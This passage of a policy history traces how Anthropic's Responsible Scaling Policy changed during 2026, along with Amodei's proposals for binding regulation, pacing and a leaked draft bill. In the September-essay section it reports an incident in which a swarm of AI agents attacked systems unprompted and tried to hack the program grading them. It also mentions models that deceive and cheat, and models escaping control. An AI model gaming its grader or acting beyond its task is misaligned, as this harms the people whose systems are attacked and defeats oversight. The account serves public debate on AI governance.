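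A transparency law also does little to stop a company from withdrawing a promise. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can revise much of its RSP without changing what California enforces.

### How the pause commitment changed

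The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

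The second version, in force from October 2024, kept the pause commitment but added alternatives. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, executives could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of its answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, though it said such steps "should rarely be necessary". Meanwhile, it would not train any model that was equally or more capable. If a model in training became that capable, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Training could then resume even if the safeguards on use were unfinished.

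The second version also contained a wider exception, which no longer had to involve a rogue state. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

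Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, sets out what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to these recommendations. The company now promises to delay development or release in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

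In one of these situations, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

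Suppose Anthropic and one rival are both about to build a highly capable model, and the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither condition applies and Anthropic is not obliged to wait. The critics of 2023 worried about this kind of race. A model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon, but could not speed up AI research so dramatically, would not trigger either condition.

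### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade other companies and governments, but models reached a "zone of ambiguity" in which the company could neither show that they were dangerous nor rule it out. Anthropic took precautions itself, but its uncertainty weakened the case that everyone else should do the same.

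The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. RAND considered SL5, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its commitment by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have betrayed the policy's intent.

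These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Under the old policy, Anthropic aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, while the new policy starts from the combined risk to the world from all developers. METR had warned in 2023 that careless companies might pull ahead if only the careful ones slowed down. Anthropic added that a company that fell behind could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

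Ambiguous test results do not in themselves justify dropping the pause, because Anthropic already had a rule for them, which it had followed with Claude Opus 4. The security argument is stronger, but it concerns SL5, one level above the SL4 that version 3.0 recommends to the industry for its most dangerous category of models. It shows that a single company could not reach SL5, but is weaker evidence about SL4. The case for dropping the pause therefore depends mostly on the claim about competitors, and Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

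### What replaced it

Version 3.0 gives two sets of precautions for each capability threshold, one that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and a more ambitious one that it recommends to the industry. The difference is clearest for models that could help an expert team create a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model, which would probably require SL4 security. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the threat.

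Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what the company intends to do next. Its targets are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic reports its progress towards them. One target was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this target on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The roadmap can evidently lead to useful work. But Anthropic had said it was moderately confident of reaching this goal, and a target chosen on that basis does not replace a rule about what to do when safety work fails.

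Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous its models are, what protects against those dangers, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of other developers' models. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise Amodei and the official responsible for the policy can approve it.

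These reports contain far more reasoning than the 2023 policy required, though not always more precision. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, where a model has harmful aims its developers have missed, is "very unlikely". Campos objected to the same kind of wording in 2023.

External review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the public version omits too much. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and must have no financial interest in the company. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks only whether Anthropic followed its main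 procedures.

### Revisions after February

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations beyond the two it had listed. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the wording leaves the decision to pause to the company. Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

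Anthropic had more trouble defining "highly capable". In version 3.1, it explained that a model would qualify by doubling the rate of progress in what AI can do, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If better algorithms and more computation normally produced a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), because two years' growth would fit into one. A model could also qualify by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

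Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, narrowed the first test. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly to the research. A model would not qualify on this ground if AI were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems accelerate the development of their successors. Each change to this definition alters when the remaining promises to delay and the compulsory external review apply.

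### The dispute over a broken promise

Jared Kaplan defended the change in *Time* magazine, saying that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training models while its competitors continued. Karnofsky, who had argued for conditional pauses in 2023 and now worked at Anthropic, also defended the change. Amodei defended it himself in October 2026. Critics included Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. GovAI's assessment was mixed.

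The policy's wording supports the complaint that Anthropic broke a promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy in its text as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Such a commitment matters most to people who act on it before the company has to honour it. Someone might have joined Anthropic because of it, or defended the company to sceptics. Anthropic itself had cited its experience with the policy when it sought changes to SB 1047.

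In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed the board to amend it, and since 2024 it had included a warning that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor neglected its own. Anthropic also publicly announced and explained the change. It could have kept the pause commitment in the policy and avoided pausing by interpreting ambiguous tests generously, which would have been harder for outsiders to detect.

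The timing gives some support to both sides, because Anthropic dropped the commitment before it required a pause but also before anyone could see whether the company would honor it. On 10 February, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing that capability threshold would not have forced a pause, because the old policy required only ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the risks of misalignment were under control. The next thresholds would have required ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not defined.

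In version 3.0, Anthropic also concedes that one company's idea of a good safety argument may differ greatly from another's. It writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide which of them must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

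## June to December 2026: Amodei calls for binding tests and a slower pace

In June 2026, about four months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Amodei asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a law that would let governments block the release of a dangerous model. He wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI".

### Why transparency was no longer enough

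Amodei says Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but the company did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. In his view, a detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the worst risks, while transparency laws would provide the evidence for a more precise law later.

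Amodei drew this lesson partly from the RSP. He wrote in a footnote that when a company sets itself a fixed list of safety requirements, items that hardly matter are very likely to take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He gave no data for the figure but said Anthropic had seen this happen several times.

By June, Amodei thought the risks had become clear. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a page published alongside the essay, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and risks from autonomous AI not long afterwards. The evidence he stressed most came from his own company's model, not from the disclosures that transparency laws had begun to require.

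He now compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies make them badly. He wanted a regime like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. To prevent political favouritism, this power would cover only those four risks.

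Aviation is a closer precedent than biosafety in one respect. Aircraft manufacturers, like AI companies, are private businesses that sell to the public, and a regulator must approve their aircraft first. But aviation regulators can specify what loads a wing must survive, while nobody has a comparable test for a model's full abilities. Amodei treated the comparison as provisional because the most powerful systems might soon look more like nuclear materials and need stricter control.

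Anthropic filled in some details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic asked for less on testing than Amodei did. Developers would run their own tests and hire at least one independent evaluator to review the results.

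OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that OpenAI specified preemption in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depended on. Anthropic's plan shared part of this weakness because it relied on "qualified" evaluators, and governments and industry had not yet set standards for them.

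### How his account compares with the record

Amodei's account of the history fits 2025 better than 2023. The mandatory tests he asked Congress for in July 2023 are closer to his June 2026 proposal than to a transparency law. Regulators lacked good measurements in 2023 too, but he proposed developing them alongside the testing regime. In his August 2024 letter to California's governor, he still treated transparency alone as too weak, and it became his main request only in 2025.

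He was more consistent about timing. In the same letter to the governor, he had guessed that prescriptive rules like those for aircraft might make sense in two to three years, and the June essay appeared a little under two years later.

He also gave two reasons for having asked for less: detailed rules would have missed the real risks, and politically, measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible". In a December reply to a critic on X, he relied mainly on the political reason. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation of the reply in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei wrote that SB 1047 was almost certain to be vetoed unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that Anthropic was not yet large enough to count. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafted alternative versions, wrote most of Anthropic's letter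 requesting amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He also called the governor to repeat his cautious support.

In June, by contrast, he had said his feelings about the bill were mixed because laws of that kind might aim at the wrong risks. He may well have held both views, but it matters which one led Anthropic to ask the state not to enforce the contents of safety protocols before harm occurred. The company's letter had defended that request as the better way to regulate, not as a concession needed to get a bill signed.

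### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose Anthropic is developing a model that may help someone build a biological weapon. In a trial, people with basic scientific training plan an attack much better with the model than with the internet alone, but nobody can tell whether they would succeed. Anthropic has not finished the safeguards.

| | Who tests | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
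| Version 1.0 of the RSP (2023) | Anthropic, with experts it chooses | Anthropic's executives; the board can amend the policy | Anthropic stops training if ASL-3 security is missing, and holds back the release until it finishes the safeguards or shows that the alarm was false |
| Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic; outside review only in limited cases | Amodei and the official responsible for the policy, or the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Anthropic applies the protections it has planned and explains the remaining risk in a Risk Report, but has no duty to wait |
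| June 2026 proposal | The developer, with an independent evaluator | The government | The government can block or reverse the release and fine a company that breaks the rules |

Version 1.0 gives the most cautious result, but it bound only Anthropic, and only until the board changed it. The June proposal would put every large developer under the same authority. This addresses Anthropic's main stated reason for dropping its pause commitment, which was that rivals would carry on. But the proposal would not tie specific safeguards to specific capabilities. Officials would have to judge that the risk was unacceptable, and Amodei set no figure for that, just as Anthropic had set none for "unlikely" in 2023. The power would also cover only deployment, so a company could keep training the model and using it internally.

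### The charge of regulatory capture

In August the technology investor David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He also attacked the idea of a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers.

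Amodei read economic theory about regulatory capture while he was working on SB 1047. In the reply that 凤凰网 translated, he concluded that capture was real in some industries but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made almost no sense. The June thresholds support him on one point, because they would exempt a start-up with little revenue. But they do not prevent the largest companies from influencing the agency or the evaluators that judge them. A leaked draft bill soon made that concern more pressing.

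### The September essay on pacing

Before the leak, Amodei had begun to argue for slowing AI itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that safety work might not keep up. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

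By "pacing" he did not mean halting training. Developers would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. These embedded evaluators could examine training methods as well as finished models, check whether the company kept its commitments, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
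2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators at once, without waiting for its rivals. They had begun work by November.

Amodei wrote that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Yet he told senators that year that a slowdown might be necessary, and his company made its pause commitment. These positions are compatible, because a company can have good reason to wait for a missing safeguard even when a general pause would achieve little. He now argued that one or two extra years spent studying models that could already deceive and cheat might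 greatly reduce the risk.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. The objection applies more strongly to voluntary coordination between companies than to embedded evaluators, who could at least show outsiders whether a company was keeping its promises.

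### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) set out its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

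Under those terms, the model in the example above would probably go on sale, because Commerce would have to prove that harm was imminent and the trial neither establishes the danger nor rules it out. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and took the opposite approach, requiring ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out the danger.

The draft would also have preempted state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were already working on a draft bill that combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

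Critics compared Anthropic's text with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's text was much weaker and might make a dangerous release even harder to stop legally. Under Anthropic's text, evaluators could certify themselves, and the developers they assessed could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

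Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes an explanation from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, so the company drafted one for a few congressional offices. The draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new. The company told lawmakers that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

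In December Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes, saying that the text should not have looked like a complete bill, that its preemption clause was too broad, and that he had not read it himself. He still maintained that Anthropic had always lobbied for what it proposed in public, but the draft does not support this claim. In June he had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, and his company had opposed preemption by any federal law weaker than its own framework.

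His defence of using the courts was better. He argued that officials with unlimited power to block a release may never have to follow a rigorous procedure and may end up approving too much, whereas an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge has to work carefully. This is a good argument for judicial review, but it is not a reason to require that the harm be imminent. Even a rigorous agency would struggle to prove imminent harm from a model with ambiguous test results.

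### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

The draft also angered Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. In a post that Mowshowitz summarises, Calvin listed nine actions by Anthropic that he thought inconsistent with its stated concern for safety. Four concerned its expansion: a team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion in computing, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on faster AI research. Two concerned its policies. Version 3.0 had dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, and the separate Frontier Compliance Framework had no binding rules on internal use of models. The others were the draft bill, a remark by the company that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed incidents of hacking by Claude on misconfiguration. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

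Amodei replied at length, listing choices that had lost Anthropic money or political favour. They included its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and its strict biological safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepted that the losses were substantial, but thought that circumstances had forced some of the decisions.

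Amodei responded to the points Calvin himself raised. He said the expansion was ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better. He defended version 3.0 and the compliance framework, saying the company needed flexibility.

Flexibility is a good reason to revise a list of tests or safeguards, as he had argued in June, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, since a company can rewrite its requirements and still promise to wait until it meets them. His list of sacrifices is evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue when its leaders think it should, but it does not replace the pause commitment, which was meant to let outsiders know in advance when that would happen.

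### Five principles and a delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) quotes and assesses the principles in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

1. **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
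2. **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier developer gives them roughly the access of employees.
4. **A speed limit:** a company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier:** the government can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

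The fifth principle revives the if-then commitment that Anthropic abandoned in February and would apply it to all AI companies. It also goes further than the June proposal by covering training and internal use, so in the biological example the government could intervene before Anthropic had a finished model to sell.

Amodei also changed his position on state law. In 2025 he had been willing to let a federal transparency standard displace state laws. Now he wanted any federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses this passage. Amodei added that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability for carelessness.

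Anthropic took two voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation by about two months, on the generous assumption that the requirement began in January 2027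 and applied to every improvement. All these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, so comparing them is more informative than relying on any single number.

Lifland supported the first three principles and thought waiting periods were promising, but disagreed with Amodei about how long it would take to make AI safe. He expected this to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible and an international agreement. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

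### Acting first and asking for law again

Much as in 2023, Amodei asked for a law, his company adopted part of it voluntarily, and he presented the result as an example for others. He still relied on the race to the top, and now described how it worked in recruitment. When candidates joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and he said those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He admitted that the method works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thought this was a bad tradeoff if the standard at the "top" is inadequate.

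Legislators can learn more from some of the new steps than from others. Embedded evaluators let outsiders see how the company behaves between releases, which the original RSP did not. The 14-day wait is a trial of a possible rule. Anthropic can learn what it costs and how to decide which models it covers, although the wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposed for the law. The training delay is less useful as a prototype because it is a single decision with no stated trigger, so it can't show how a company would respond when a test result required it to stop. Investors also didn't seem to find it expensive. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

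In a greater change from 2023, Amodei no longer offered company policy as the stage before regulation, but asked for binding and voluntary measures at the same time. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Federal legislation had largely stalled, but Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders wanted a bill, which President Trump might still oppose. Amodei said in December that he would personally join the coming debates, and that Anthropic would support or seek to amend state and federal bills according to how well they matched his principles.
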